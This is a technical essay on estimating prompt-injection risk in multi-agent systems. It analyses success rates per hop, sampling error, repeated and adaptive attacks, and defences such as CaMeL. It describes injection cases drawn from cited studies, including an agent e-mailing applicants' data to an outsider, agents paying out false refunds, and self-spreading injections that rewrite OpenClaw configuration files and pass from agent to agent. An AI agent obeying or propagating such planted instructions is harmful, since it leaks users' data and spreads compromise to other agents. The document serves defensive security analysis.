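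Agents that choose their own recipients are harder still. AgentFlow can handle routing code that lists the possible next agents, but when an agent picks a recipient from a directory, the code has no such list. The cautious solution is to draw an edge from every agent to every other. With ten agents, that makes 90 edges, most of which may never carry a message.

An analysis done before launch therefore describes the system only as it was when it was analyzed. Xavier and colleagues warn that if the graph changes while the system is running, the earlier guarantees may not hold unless someone checks the new graph.

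### Tracking flows at run time

NeuroTaint, the program presented in *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026), analyses logs of what an agent did. It labels text from outside sources and stores the labels with anything the agent saves to memory, so it can identify the text in later sessions. When the agent uses a sensitive tool, NeuroTaint searches the tool's arguments for the outside text, word for word or paraphrased. If it finds none, it uses a language model to judge whether the agent would have made the same call if the outside text had been neutral. This second check is meant to catch text that changes which tool the agent uses without appearing in the arguments.

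NeuroTaint was tested on 400 scenarios, and in half of them outside text was meant to influence a sensitive tool. It missed 13 of those 200 and raised 16 false alarms on the other 200. An earlier system called FIDES, which treats a path from source to tool as strong evidence of influence, missed 92 and raised 106 false alarms. In this benchmark, the existence of a path was a poor predictor of whether outside text had influenced the tool.

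Such logs could supply both edges and rates, since they record how often text that got past one hop also got past the next. But small detection errors can greatly distort the rates when attacks rarely succeed. NeuroTaint's false-alarm rate was 16 in 200, or 8%. If planted text influenced the tool in 1% of runs, a detector with the same error rates would report influence in about 9%. Everyday use would probably produce fewer false alarms, because some of the harmless scenarios were designed to be difficult, but a developer would still have to check the reported cases before calculating a rate from them.

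Logs also contain only the paths that an agent has already taken, whereas AgentFlow can find a dangerous path that nobody has used yet. NeuroTaint, however, can record the use of a tool that did not exist when the program started. Combining edges from both methods would give a more complete graph than using either method alone.

### Removing an edge or lowering its rate

If a complete graph contains no path from the attacker to the target, the probability of compromise is zero and there is no need to measure rates. A restriction that software enforces on every path can remove those paths, but a filter that sometimes fails leaves the edge in place and only lowers its rate. *SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that follows labels between agents and holds back irreversible actions until it has checked the whole path. The system reduced average attack success from 69.3%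 to 12.7%, but the paths still exist, so an estimate still needs a rate for them.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily one can mistake a lower rate for a removed edge. It studies CaMeL, a design originally for single agents. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program that fixes in advance which tools the agent may call. A second model reads untrusted text but has no tools. The text can affect the values the program handles and which branches run, but cannot add a new tool call.

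This protection can fail when one CaMeL agent gives instructions to another. In the researchers' demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants' details to be sent to a colleague on the workplace messaging service Slack. A database agent fetched the records, which included a planted instruction. The coordinating agent pasted the summary into its request to a notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and also e-mailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

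The researchers' solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately. Its software rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. They tested five models with 949 attacks in each configuration. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that succeeded against the individually protected agents had crossed from one agent to another inside an instruction, a path that multi-CaMeL was designed to close.

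The test result alone can't establish that the path is gone. GPT-5.5 without CaMeL also had no successful attacks in 949 attempts, and Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks might well succeed against it. Zero successes in 949 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%. At that rate, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts would succeed. With the edge removed, the probability would stay at zero however many times the attacker tried. The calculation can use zero for multi-CaMeL, but not for GPT-5.5, because of the rule that multi-CaMeL's software enforces.

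That zero is conditional, because the current software can miss some indirect influences, as when an untrusted value determines which branch of a program runs. The guarantee also covers only systems in which each agent takes instructions from a single parent, not those in which agents share memory or message one another freely. The restrictions also reduced the agents' ability to complete tasks. On a separate set of industrial tasks, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the task success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2, though the loss was smaller for the two strongest models.

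A restriction may also protect only some of a tool's arguments. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical treatment of such systems, describes a mail tool that checks whether a message's subject and body are free of untrusted influence. The paper's proof guarantees that planted text cannot change the subject or body of any message that passes the check. It doesn't guarantee this for the recipient, which is all an attacker needs to change to steal a genuine message. A single edge from the agent to the mail tool can't represent this difference, so the graph needs a separate edge for each argument. The edges for the subject and body can then have a rate of zero, but the edge for the recipient still needs a measured rate.

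## Repeated injection tests: what a success rate says about one step

Every edge that stays on the graph needs a success rate. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* uses 14 attacks to measure rates for several kinds of edge in one six-agent system. It does not test whether multiplying those rates along a route predicts the success rate of an end-to-end attack.

### The six-agent test

The system analyses financial documents. An orchestrator divides the work among five specialist agents, which retrieve company filings, run calculations, analyse records, check results against regulations and produce the output. The researchers made 50 versions of each attack.

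| Where the attack acts | Success rates of the individual attacks | Average |
|---|---|---|
| User's input to the orchestrator | 22%, 18%, 16% | 19% |
| Tool outputs | 48%, 44%, 42%, 38% | 43% |
| Messages between agents | 36%, 34%, 28%, 26% | 31% |
| The orchestrator's coordination of the others | 32%, 28%, 24% | 28% |

An attempt succeeded if the target agent did something outside its permitted scope. Attacks through user input and tool outputs start at an outside source and end with an agent's action. Their success rates, like CAISI's hijacking rates, therefore already cover both the hop from text to model and the hop from model to action.

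The message attacks start later in the attack path. In the one that succeeded 36% of the time, an agent that the attacker already controls plants instructions in its reply to another agent. This success rate is roughly the conditional rate used in the chain rule for an edge between agents. It may be too high, because an agent that has just fallen for an injection might write a less persuasive message than the researchers did.

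The 28% success rate for attacks through the orchestrator is much harder to assign to a single step. The study describes these attacks as turning the compromise of one agent into a failure of the whole system, but it doesn't make clear whether each attempt began with an agent already compromised. If each did, the route from a tool output through a specialist to the orchestrator has a probability of about 0.43 × 0.28, or 12%. If each attempt began with text from outside, the 28% already includes the first compromise and covers the whole route. Giving each category its own edge would also bring in the message rate, for a probability of 0.43 × 0.31 × 0.28, or 3.7%.

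The end point is also a problem, because one of the orchestrator attacks counts as a success when the orchestrator fails to stop a workflow that has gone wrong. That is a serious fault, but no data has left the company and no money has moved by then, so an estimate of the risk of theft would need at least one more hop.

Two rates on the same route may also come from different models, because the researchers ran every attack on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B and reported the highest of the three results. Taking the highest result pushes the rates up, too. If all three models had a true rate of 30%, the highest of three 50-attempt results would average roughly 35%.

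With all four defences in place, the success rates for the four categories are 3.8%, 4.6%, 1.2% and 3.4%. Their average, weighted by the number of attacks, is 3.2%, but the study reports 4.2% overall. The 1.2% also can't come from 50 attempts at each of the four message attacks, because 1.2% of 200 is 2.4 attempts. The defended rates must come from some other number of attempts, so a reader can't calculate their sampling error.

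All three models date from 2024, and their undefended rates are probably higher than those of current models. The difference between user input and tool outputs seems to have lasted, though. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates for attacks typed into the chat and higher rates for attacks that arrive through tools and outside content.

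### Sampling error over one hop and over three

One of the attacks on tool outputs, which hides instructions in the response from an outside software service, succeeded in 22 of 50 attempts. The observed rate is 44%, but another 50 attempts would probably give a different number. The Wilson interval is a standard way to show how far off such a rate might be:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

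Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate about 95% of the time. For 22 successes in 50 attempts, the interval runs from 31% to 58%.

This range is wide enough to make most of the ranking within a category unreliable. The best attack on tool outputs succeeded 24 times and the worst 19 times, a difference that chance could easily produce. The gap between user input and tool outputs is more reliable because it is based on 150 attempts in one category and 200 in the other.

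The uncertainty grows when rates are multiplied. Suppose an attack has to cross three hops and testers tried each one 50 times, always starting from a state in which the earlier hops had already succeeded. If the attack succeeded 22 times at each hop, the estimated success rate for the whole route is 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44, or 8.5%. Multiplying the three lower confidence limits gives 3%, and multiplying the three upper limits gives 19%. That range is too wide, because reaching either end would require all three estimates to be far off in the same direction.

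A better method adds the squared relative errors of the hops. For one hop, the squared relative error is about (1 − p)/(np), which is 0.56/22, or 0.0255. The sum for three hops is 0.076, and its square root is 0.28, so the standard error is about 28% of the estimate. Calculating the 95% interval on a log scale keeps the lower limit above zero. The interval for the route's probability runs from 8.5% ÷ 1.72 to 8.5% × 1.72, or about 5% to 15%.

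The testers could have used the same 150 attempts on complete attacks. They would have expected about 13 successes, which gives a Wilson interval of 5% to 14%. Testing the hops separately has no advantage here, and it requires setting up a realistic state of partial compromise for the later hops.

Testing each hop separately is much more useful when attacks rarely succeed. If each of three hops had a true success rate of 10%, 50 attempts at each would give about five successes per hop, enough to estimate the 0.1% product to within a factor of about four. If the same 150 attempts were complete attacks, there would be an 86% chance that none succeeded. Developers of well-defended systems face these low rates, which are the best statistical argument for measuring hops separately.

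These intervals assume that the attempts are independent, which is optimistic for the six-agent test. The researchers wrote some attacks by hand, produced more by changing names and formatting, and revised the versions that failed early on. Fifty variations on a few ideas provide less information than 50 separate ideas, so the interval should be wider than 31% to 58%.

### Rates that count different things

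Multiplying two success rates can be invalid even when both are correct. Yang and colleagues audited 44 evaluations and benchmarks for multi-agent systems and found that closely related studies use different threat models, units of analysis and metrics.

Besides success rates per attempt, the researchers in the six-agent test report that 67% of the agents were vulnerable, meaning that four of the six committed at least one violation during the tests. This figure can only rise as testers try more attacks. It is not the probability that a given attempt succeeds, so it should never be used as an edge probability in the attack graph.

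Rates per message and per run are easy to confuse. If an agent follows the instructions in 5% of hostile messages, a run contains ten of them, and the outcomes are independent, the attacker succeeds at least once in about 40% of runs. A study of this system would report 5% if it counted messages and 40% if it counted runs. An analyst who assigns the 40% to an edge of the attack graph and then adjusts for ten messages would count the repetition twice.

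A step's reported success rate may also include the steps before it. *IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested data theft in two stages, in which the agent first retrieves private information and then sends it to the attacker. With the model MiniMax-M2.7, the attack retrieved the information in 75% of 128 cases and completed the theft in 44.5%. The second percentage covers both stages, so the conditional rate for sending is the 57 completed thefts divided by the 96 retrievals, or 59%. For Qwen3.5-27B, the same calculation gives 96%. The sending stage therefore stopped about 41% of the attacks that reached it on MiniMax-M2.7 and about 4% on Qwen3.5-27B.

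Researchers also disagree about what an injection is. In *METAPI*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) separate attacks from ordinary attempts to influence an agent by what a text's owner has the authority to claim or decide. A job candidate may describe their own qualifications, so an exaggerated CV isn't an injection, even if the agent believes it, but a CV that tells the agent to hire the candidate is. A test that counted both as injections would usually have a different success rate from one that counted only the second, even with the same agent and CVs.

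Some collections of attacks can't supply a success rate. In *Blocking at the Boundary*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) collected 479 attacks on the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. They kept an attack only if it reached its target, and they state that the collection doesn't estimate a success rate. In one attack, an agent handling a shop's refunds read a false record and paid out an extra $3,612.59.

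An attack that has worked once may still fail most of the time. Suppose someone writes 1,000 attacks that each work 5% of the time, tries each one once, and keeps the 50 or so that succeed. If they tried those again, only about 5% would work.

The collection can still supply a rate for a later step. Liu and colleagues used it to test an auditor, a model that reviews each consequential action before the agent carries it out. Claude Sonnet 5, acting as the auditor, blocked 86% of the actions that would have advanced an attack. The remaining 14% estimates the conditional rate at which such an action gets past the auditor once the agent has decided to take it. This rate is per action, though, and one attack may need several actions. The attacks were also not designed to fool an auditor, and attacks that were might get past it more often.

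### Repeated attempts

Developers now publish enough results to check the formula for k independent attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^k, on several models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, includes results on a benchmark from Gray Swan. The benchmark has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks that people submitted in public competitions. The attacks are meant to cause irreversible harm, such as data theft, data destruction or unwanted payments.

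Single attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. The 15-attempt success rate was 9.2% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% for most of the others. Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described that model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test it reported.

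The table compares the formula with measured results. The last row comes from VentureBeat's account of the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, and the other rows come from the card for Fable 5.1. The "measured" column gives the success rate after all the attempts. In the last four rows, this is the share of scenarios that the attacker broke at least once.

| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
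|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.4% | 15 | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.6% | 15 | 8.6% | 6.5% |
| Fable 5.1, web browsing | 2.64% | 10 | 23% | 9.1% |
| Sonnet 5, coding, older Shade attacker | 0.3% | 200 | 45% | 17.5% |
| Opus 5, coding, older Shade attacker | 2.68% | 200 | 99.6% | 67.5% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer's screen | 17.8% | 200 | 100% | 78.6% |

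The formula's estimate is too high in every row. Fable 5.1's result on the Gray Swan benchmark is only a weak test of the formula, because the reported 0.1% per attempt is rounded. At exactly 0.1%, the formula gives 1.5% over 15 attempts, and the measured figure was 1.0%. But the true rate per attempt could be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.15%, for which the formula gives 0.7% to 2.2%.

The overestimate arises because successes cluster in the scenarios where the model is weak. The browsing test shows this most clearly. Fable 5.1 faced 110 scenarios with ten attempts at each. The attacker succeeded 29 times, but only in ten of the scenarios. If every scenario had been equally hard, the successes would have spread over about 26 of them.

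Suppose that each attempt has a 20% chance of success against half of all targets and no chance against the other half. The average success rate is 10%, and from that the formula predicts a 79% chance of success within 15 attempts. The true chance is 48%, because repeated attempts can only succeed against the first half. After 14 failures against the same target, the chance that the next attempt succeeds has fallen from 10% to 0.8%.

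The same thing happens with any mixture of easier and harder targets. If the attempts at each target are independent and the attacker doesn't improve, applying the formula to the average rate never gives too low a result. The result is exact only when all targets are equally hard or k is 1.

The effect of variation between attack texts, by contrast, depends on whether the attacker changes the text between attempts. If each attempt uses a new text chosen at random, the formula still holds even when some texts are stronger than others, because every attempt has the same average chance of success. If the attacker sends one text 15 times, a weak text stays weak, so the formula's estimate is again too high. In the extreme case, where the agent always responds to the same text in the same way, 15 attempts are no more likely to succeed than one.

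Many attempts at a few scenarios can also make a result look more precise than it is. The 78.6% for Opus 4.6 equals 11 out of 14, and Anthropic's September test of the same kind has 14 scenarios, so the February test probably had 14 as well. At 200 attempts each, that makes 2,800 attempts. But the sample size for predicting whether an attacker could break a new scenario is only 14, and the Wilson interval for 11 out of 14 runs from 52% to 92%.

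For a route with several hops, the result also depends on whether the repetition is applied to each hop or to the whole route. Suppose there are two hops that each succeed 10% of the time, and an attacker has 15 independent attempts. If every attempt has to start from the beginning, each has a 1% chance of completing the route, and the chance that at least one does is 14%. Calculating the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts for each hop, and then multiplying, gives 0.79 × 0.79, or 63%. That would be right only if the attacker could make 15 attempts at the first hop, keep whatever access they gained, and then make 15 more at the second. This might be possible with an instruction stored in an agent's memory, but not with an e-mail that the agent reads once and forgets.

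The measured rate for 15 attempts is therefore better than a calculated one if the real attacker also gets about 15. For a different number of attempts, a developer can apply the formula to each scenario separately and average the results. This requires the success rate for every scenario, which system cards seldom include.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

All this assumes the attacker's chance of success stays the same from one attempt to the next. A real attacker may learn from failures, which raises the later chances, or may alert the defenders, who can then block further attempts. Variation between targets makes the formula's estimate too high and learning makes it too low, so nobody can say in advance whether the estimate will be too high or too low for a skilled attacker.

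A fixed attack set doesn't capture how attackers learn between attempts. Its great advantage is that testers can repeat it on every new model, but the success rate depends on which attacks it contains. According to figures that Schneier quoted in July 2026, 0.2% of single attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against Opus 5, as did 2.0% of attackers with 15 attempts. In September the figures for the same model were 0.4% and 4.8%. In between, Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report and begun testing with safety classifiers that can hand a request to an older model. The new attacks are probably the main reason for the rise, but the two changes came together, so this isn't certain.

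A low rate may also just mean that the attack set lacks one that works. The security company PromptArmor says in *FrontierBreach* that its benchmark is the only known one with a successful attack on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has an interest in saying so, but if it is right, every other known benchmark would have given that model an edge rate of zero.

Chen and colleagues measured what an attacker gains by adapting. Their program tries an attack, observes what the agent does, and has a language model revise the text after each failure. They compared it with the fixed texts supplied with two benchmarks, testing the same four models on both. On InjecAgent, the fixed texts succeeded in 0% to 4% of cases and the adaptive attacker in 33% to 90%. On AgentDojo, the fixed texts succeeded in 12% to 33% of cases and the adaptive attacker in 18% to 48%. Adapting multiplied the success rate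 by 1.2 to 1.6 on AgentDojo but by 28 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on InjecAgent, so no standard correction could convert a fixed-text rate into an adaptive one.

Part of the gain comes from having more tries, since the program stops at the first success and counts the case as a success. Chen and colleagues separated some of the causes in a test of Qwen3.5-27B on harmful actions. The fixed texts never succeeded. Revision alone raised the rate to 18%, a larger stock of starting texts alone raised it to 24%, and the two together raised it to 67%. These adaptive rates are the chance that a search finds a text that works. To estimate the risk from an attacker who rehearses in private and then strikes once, we need the chance that the text will work again. METAPI's testing program partly addresses this by rerunning the finished attack from start to finish in the original environment.

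Rehearsal is realistic because an attacker can often buy the same product as the victim. Liu and colleagues consider attackers who can study and revise their attacks on a copy of the system but can't change anything once the real run begins. The victim would log only one attempt, even if the attacker had rehearsed thousands of times. For this attacker, k is 1, but p should be the success rate of the best attack found in rehearsal, not the average across all rehearsed attacks.

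Adaptation can change which model looks safer. The older version of Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, had a lower success rate against Opus 5 than against Fable 5.1. The order reversed with the newer, stronger version, whose success rate was 90.93% against Opus 5 and 56.87% against Fable 5.1, although an older model answered many of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate both times, but it rose from 0.3% to 19.47%.

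Running more attempts would not settle which rate to use. Each Shade result for Opus 5 comes from 8,000 attempts, and if those were independent, the sampling error on the older attacker's 2.68% would be less than half a percentage point. But the choice of attacker changes the rate by a factor of 34. In the earlier example with two routes, an invented rate of 10% for the first hop gave an estimate of 3.2%. Replacing that 10% with each Shade rate in turn would give 0.9% and 29%.

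## Spreading injections in OpenClaw: rates by stage and by hop

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests a self-spreading injection on OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs a personal AI agent on its owner's computer and connects it to messaging services. It reports how often the injection got through each of three stages, how often it got through all three, and how many agents it could pass through in a row. A reader can use these results to check how to combine stage rates, by comparing the independence product with the overall rate, and whether a rate stays the same from hop to hop. The results can't be used to test a prediction, because the stage rates and the overall rate come from the same trials.

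### Stage rates and their product

An OpenClaw agent reads a set of configuration files whenever it starts and treats their contents as its owner's instructions. The attack begins when a compromised agent contacts a clean one. In the first stage, saving, the clean agent writes the attacker's instructions into one of its own configuration files. In the second, execution, it carries them out after a restart. In the third, spreading, it passes them on to other agents.

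The instructions could arrive through a web link, a skill (OpenClaw's term for an add-on from a public marketplace), or a direct message. Zhang and colleagues combined these three routes with three harmful actions and five models, running 2,250 trials in total. The attack completed all three stages in 63% of the trials.

| Test | Saving | Execution | Spreading | Product | Observed, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
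| GLM-5 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Four models pooled | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| MiniMax-M2.5, earlier round | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 on Hermes Agent | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

The third row comes from an earlier version of the study with 180 trials, and the last row comes from 60 trials on a different agent framework. The product is lower than the observed rate in every row. For Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant model, the product is 0.17 and the observed rate is 0.40.

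These must be marginal rates, because if each were conditional on the stages before it, their product would equal the observed rate, apart from rounding. The observed rate is also never higher than the lowest stage rate in its row, as it should be when success requires all three stages. One set of figures elsewhere in the study, for skill attacks on MiniMax-M2.5, breaks this rule. The rate is 0.89 for execution but 0.91 for all three stages together, so one of those numbers is wrong or covers different trials.

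The marginal rates and the joint rate limit what the conditional rates can be. For GLM-5, at least 56% of trials passed both saving and execution, because 56% passed all stages, and at most 61% did, because only 61% passed execution. Dividing these limits by the 64% that passed saving gives a rate of 0.88 to 0.95 for execution given saving. Dividing 56% by the 61% maximum gives a rate of at least 0.92 for spreading given success at both earlier stages, so once GLM-5 had saved the instructions, the rest of the attack usually worked.

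### Dependence and pooling

The earlier round shows where the gap comes from. Of 180 trials, 166 passed saving, 153 passed execution, and the same 166 that passed saving also passed spreading. The conditional rates are therefore 166/180, 153/166 and 153/153, or 0.92, 0.92 and 1.00, and they multiply to the observed 0.85, as the chain rule requires. The marginal rate for spreading was 0.92 rather than 1.00 only because 14 agents had saved nothing and so had nothing to pass on. The independence product counts those 14 failures at all three stages, much as ATAG's scoring rule counted one injection four times.

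Pooling different kinds of attack can create a similar gap even when the stages are independent within each kind. Suppose half the trials use an attack that passes each of three stages 90% of the time, and the other half use one that passes each stage 30% of the time. The pooled rate at each stage is 60%, and multiplying the three rates gives 22%. But the first attack passes all three stages 73% of the time and the second 3%, for an average of 38%. The average is higher than the product because an attack that passes the first stage is probably the stronger one, so it is more likely to pass the next.

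The two causes can be separated in the earlier round, which had nine combinations of route and harmful action with 20 trials each. Multiplying the stage rates within each combination and averaging the nine products gives 0.73, compared with 0.72 from the pooled rates and an observed rate of 0.85. Pooling therefore accounts for less than one percentage point of the 13-point gap, and nearly all the rest comes from dependence between the stages. Dividing the Hermes Agent trials by harmful action gives a similar result.

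Pooling may matter more for GLM-5 and Kimi-K2.5. Zhang and colleagues report that some models blocked certain harmful actions at the execution stage, while skill attacks succeeded against all five models, so the mixture was less uniform than in the earlier round. We can't tell from a model's totals how much of its gap is due to this.

### A fork in the graph

Saving the injected instructions makes both execution and spreading possible, and neither of those stages needs the other. When Zhang and colleagues tested OpenClaw's own security settings by restricting the commands an agent could run, execution fell to zero, but saving stayed at 0.75 and spreading at 0.70. The attack graph should therefore not make spreading depend on execution, even though the stages are listed in that order.

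Under this restriction, both the independence product and the observed rate of completing all three stages were zero. Zero is correct if the named harm is the forbidden command, but very misleading if the harm is the injection reaching other agents. A second setting confined the agent's file changes to a temporary container, so the instructions never reached the real configuration file and all three stage rates were zero. An analyst who recorded only the overall rate would have rated the two settings as equally good.

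The attack's spread therefore depends on the joint rate for saving and spreading. In the earlier round, this was 166 out of 180, or 0.92, while the rate for all three stages was lower, at 0.85. Zhang and colleagues use a three-stage rate in their epidemic model, which is a cautious choice if some agents carry the injection without acting on it.

### Retries that don't start again

The full attack succeeded against DeepSeek-V3.2 in 54% of trials on the first attempt and in 78% once retries were allowed. The earlier round permitted up to three attempts per trial. If the same limit applied here and attempts were independent, the expected success rate would be 1 − 0.46³, or 90%. With two attempts, it would be 79%.

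The formula that gives 90% doesn't describe this experiment, because the testers tried again only when saving had failed. An attack that got past saving and then failed at a later stage had no second chance. Suppose each attempt at saving works two-thirds of the time, independently of the others, and the remaining stages then work 81% of the time. The attack succeeds on the first attempt in 54% of trials. Three attempts raise the rate for saving to 96% and the overall rate to 78%, as observed. Independent attempts could therefore explain the shortfall from 90% without failures again clustering on the hard targets, although other explanations would fit too.

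The overall rates seem to include these retries. They are 0.84 for MiniMax-M2.5, 0.78 for DeepSeek-V3.2, 0.56 for GLM-5 and 0.40 for Kimi-K2.5, which average about 0.65, the rate reported for the four together. Each is the chance that an attacker compromises a given agent after several tries of several messages each, so none can be used as the rate for a single message.

### From one agent to the next

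In a separate test, each newly compromised agent tried to compromise a fresh one, for up to five hops. The test used 90 chains, 30 for each route. The conditional rate per hop was 0.86 for links, 0.96 for skills and 0.74 for direct messages.

If the rate p is the same at every hop, the average number of successful hops in a five-hop chain is p + p² + p³ + p⁴ + p⁵. If chain length is instead the number of hops attempted, including the one that fails, the average is 1 + p + p² + p³ + p⁴.

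| Route | Rate per hop | Reported mean length | Predicted successful hops | Predicted attempted hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link | 0.86 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| Skill | 0.96 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| Direct message | 0.74 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 |

The 90-chain results don't define length. In the earlier round, a chain that succeeded twice and failed at the third hop had length 2, so length meant successful hops. That definition is inconsistent with the direct-message figures. Thirty chains with a mean length of 3.0 would contain 90 successful hops, which would take about 122 attempts at a rate of 0.74. That leaves 32 failures, but 30 chains can fail at most 30 times because each ends at its first failure. Rounding doesn't remove the contradiction, but it would disappear if the 0.74 were an average of rates calculated separately for each harmful action.

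If chain length counts attempts, a constant rate fits direct messages almost perfectly and slightly underestimates the other two. If it counts successes, the chains lasted much longer than a constant rate predicts, so the failures must have come mostly at late hops. The number of successes at each hop would show which reading is right. Without those counts, the 22% chance of crossing five hops (0.74 to the fifth power) is a rough estimate at best.

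A larger experiment on OpenClaw supports a roughly constant rate. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulates groups of 3 to 12 people whose assistants can't contact one another but read and write files that their users exchange. An injection in one file can enter an assistant's memory and reach the next assistant through a file the first one writes later. The researchers ran 36 simulations twice for each of four models.

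Many chains stopped only because the simulation ended, including 65 of 69 runs with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Counting these as failures to spread would have made the rate much too low, so the researchers treated their final length as unknown, as medical statisticians do with the survival time of patients still alive when a trial ends. The fitted chance of a chain going one hop further was 0.71 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.84 for Kimi-K2.6, 0.93 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.98 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

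As a check, a second estimate that doesn't assume a constant rate puts the share of chains still active at the seventh hop at 73% for GPT-OSS-120B and 85% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The constant rates give about 64% and 89%, but their confidence intervals are wide enough to cover both differences.

However, these rates are higher than edge rates, which measure how often an injection passes through a single file to a single reader. A run counts as reaching a hop if any chain in it does, and a compromised assistant may write several files that several others read, so the injection can have several chances to spread at each hop.

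### What rewriting does to a message

A link leads every agent to the same page, and a skill package is the same file each time it is installed, but a language model rewrites a direct message for each new recipient. Zhang and colleagues found that orders turned into suggestions after a few hops and that specific steps became vague or disappeared. Later recipients therefore read a weaker attack, which is a plausible reason for the lower rate of 0.74.

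The evidence that the rate falls with each further hop is weaker. In the earlier round, all 10 attempts at the first two hops succeeded, as did 10 of the 12 at later hops. If hop number had no effect, both failures would still fall among the later 12 attempts 29% of the time.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* also describes how parts of an injection are lost when assistants summarise, paraphrase or omit what they have read. Its main attack avoids most of this loss because an outside service restores the attacker's original text at every hop. Even so, infected assistants reproduced the attacker's aim in only 69% of the files they wrote, and copied the instruction for spreading it word for word in 55%. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 98% of assistants ended up with the aim in memory, but only 71% had enough of the method in memory to spread it further.

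But a message can change and still spread just as well. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) built chains of up to ten hops in which each infected agent exchanged messages with a clean one, and both then lost their conversation history and kept only their files. The attacks carried beliefs, such as that AI systems deserve rights. In some chains the belief faded while the infection rate stayed about the same. One message about AI rights lost its position on rights altogether, leaving only an appeal to treat the next agent as real and pass the appeal on.

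Selection may help explain this. Each hop started from agents that the previous hop had infected, so versions that spread badly dropped out, but nothing selected for versions that kept the original belief. A hop rate measured this way is correct for the spread of some message, but it would overstate the risk of a particular theft if the instruction to steal had disappeared at an earlier hop. To estimate the risk of a specific harm, the success criterion has to include the part of the message that causes it.

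### Exposure and compliance

In the five-hop test, the compromised agent always delivered its message to the next one. In a real system the next agent might never see it. An edge rate therefore has two factors:

P(edge) = P(exposed) × P(complies given exposed)

Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, measured both in a single agent running GPT-4o-mini. Depth here means the position of the poisoned tool result in the agent's sequence of tool calls, not the number of agents crossed. Each of the 20 tasks was designed to need three tools, and Rashidi placed the injected text at one position at a time.

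| Position of the injected text | Exposed | Complied when exposed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tool call | 18 of 20 | 12 of 18 | 60% |
| Second | 7 of 20 | 4 of 7 | 20% |
| Third | 7 of 20 | 2 of 7 | 10% |
| Fourth | 4 of 20 | 0 of 4 | 0% |
| Fifth | 1 of 20 | 0 of 1 | 0% |

Most of the drop from 60% to 20% comes from exposure, because agents often had what they needed after one tool call and answered the user without making a second. The model complied with 67% of the injections that reached it in the first tool result and 57% of those in the second. Without the middle columns, this difference in resistance would look much larger.

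Compliance also appears to fall with depth, from 67% at the first position to 57% at the second and 29% at the third. Rashidi suggests that an agent already busy with a task is harder to divert, but also points out that agents that reach a third tool are working on different tasks from those that stop at one. The samples are too small to distinguish between these explanations or to rule out chance. If compliance were the same at the first and third positions, a fall at least this large would occur about one time in ten.

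Exposure is also uncertain here because Rashidi inferred it from the number of tool calls. An agent that made at least two calls counted as exposed to text in the second tool, although agents sometimes used the tools out of order. A software fault also blocked the injected text in five combinations of task and position, and these count as no exposure. In *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a language model checks exposure more directly by reading the record of each run and labeling whether the injected text appeared and, if so, how the agent responded.

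The attacker's writing affects compliance but has little effect on exposure, which depends on the user's task and the agent's habits. When Rashidi changed the style of the injected text at the first position, compliance ranged from 28% to 79%, while exposure stayed between 90% and 95%. A developer who gives the agent a new job could therefore measure exposure again and keep the old compliance rate as a first guess.

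The results for Claude Haiku 4.5 show why a low success rate needs this breakdown before it goes into a graph. Haiku never complied in 20 trials with the text at the first position, but in nine of them it used no tools and so never read the text. Only the other 11 trials are evidence of resistance, and 0 out of 11 puts the upper end of the 95% interval for its compliance rate at about 26%, compared with 16% for 0 out of 20. Rashidi predicts that Haiku's success rate would rise towards GPT-4o-mini's 60% if it had to use tools every time. The trials suggest otherwise, since a model that complied 60% of the time would almost never resist 11 times in a row.

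*Share-Borne AI Virus* makes the same division for hops between assistants. A clean assistant that read an infected file adopted the attacker's aim 69% of the time with GPT-5.6 Luna and every time with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But only 18% to 55% of the files that clean assistants read were infected, depending on the model, and this limited the spread more than the assistants' resistance did.

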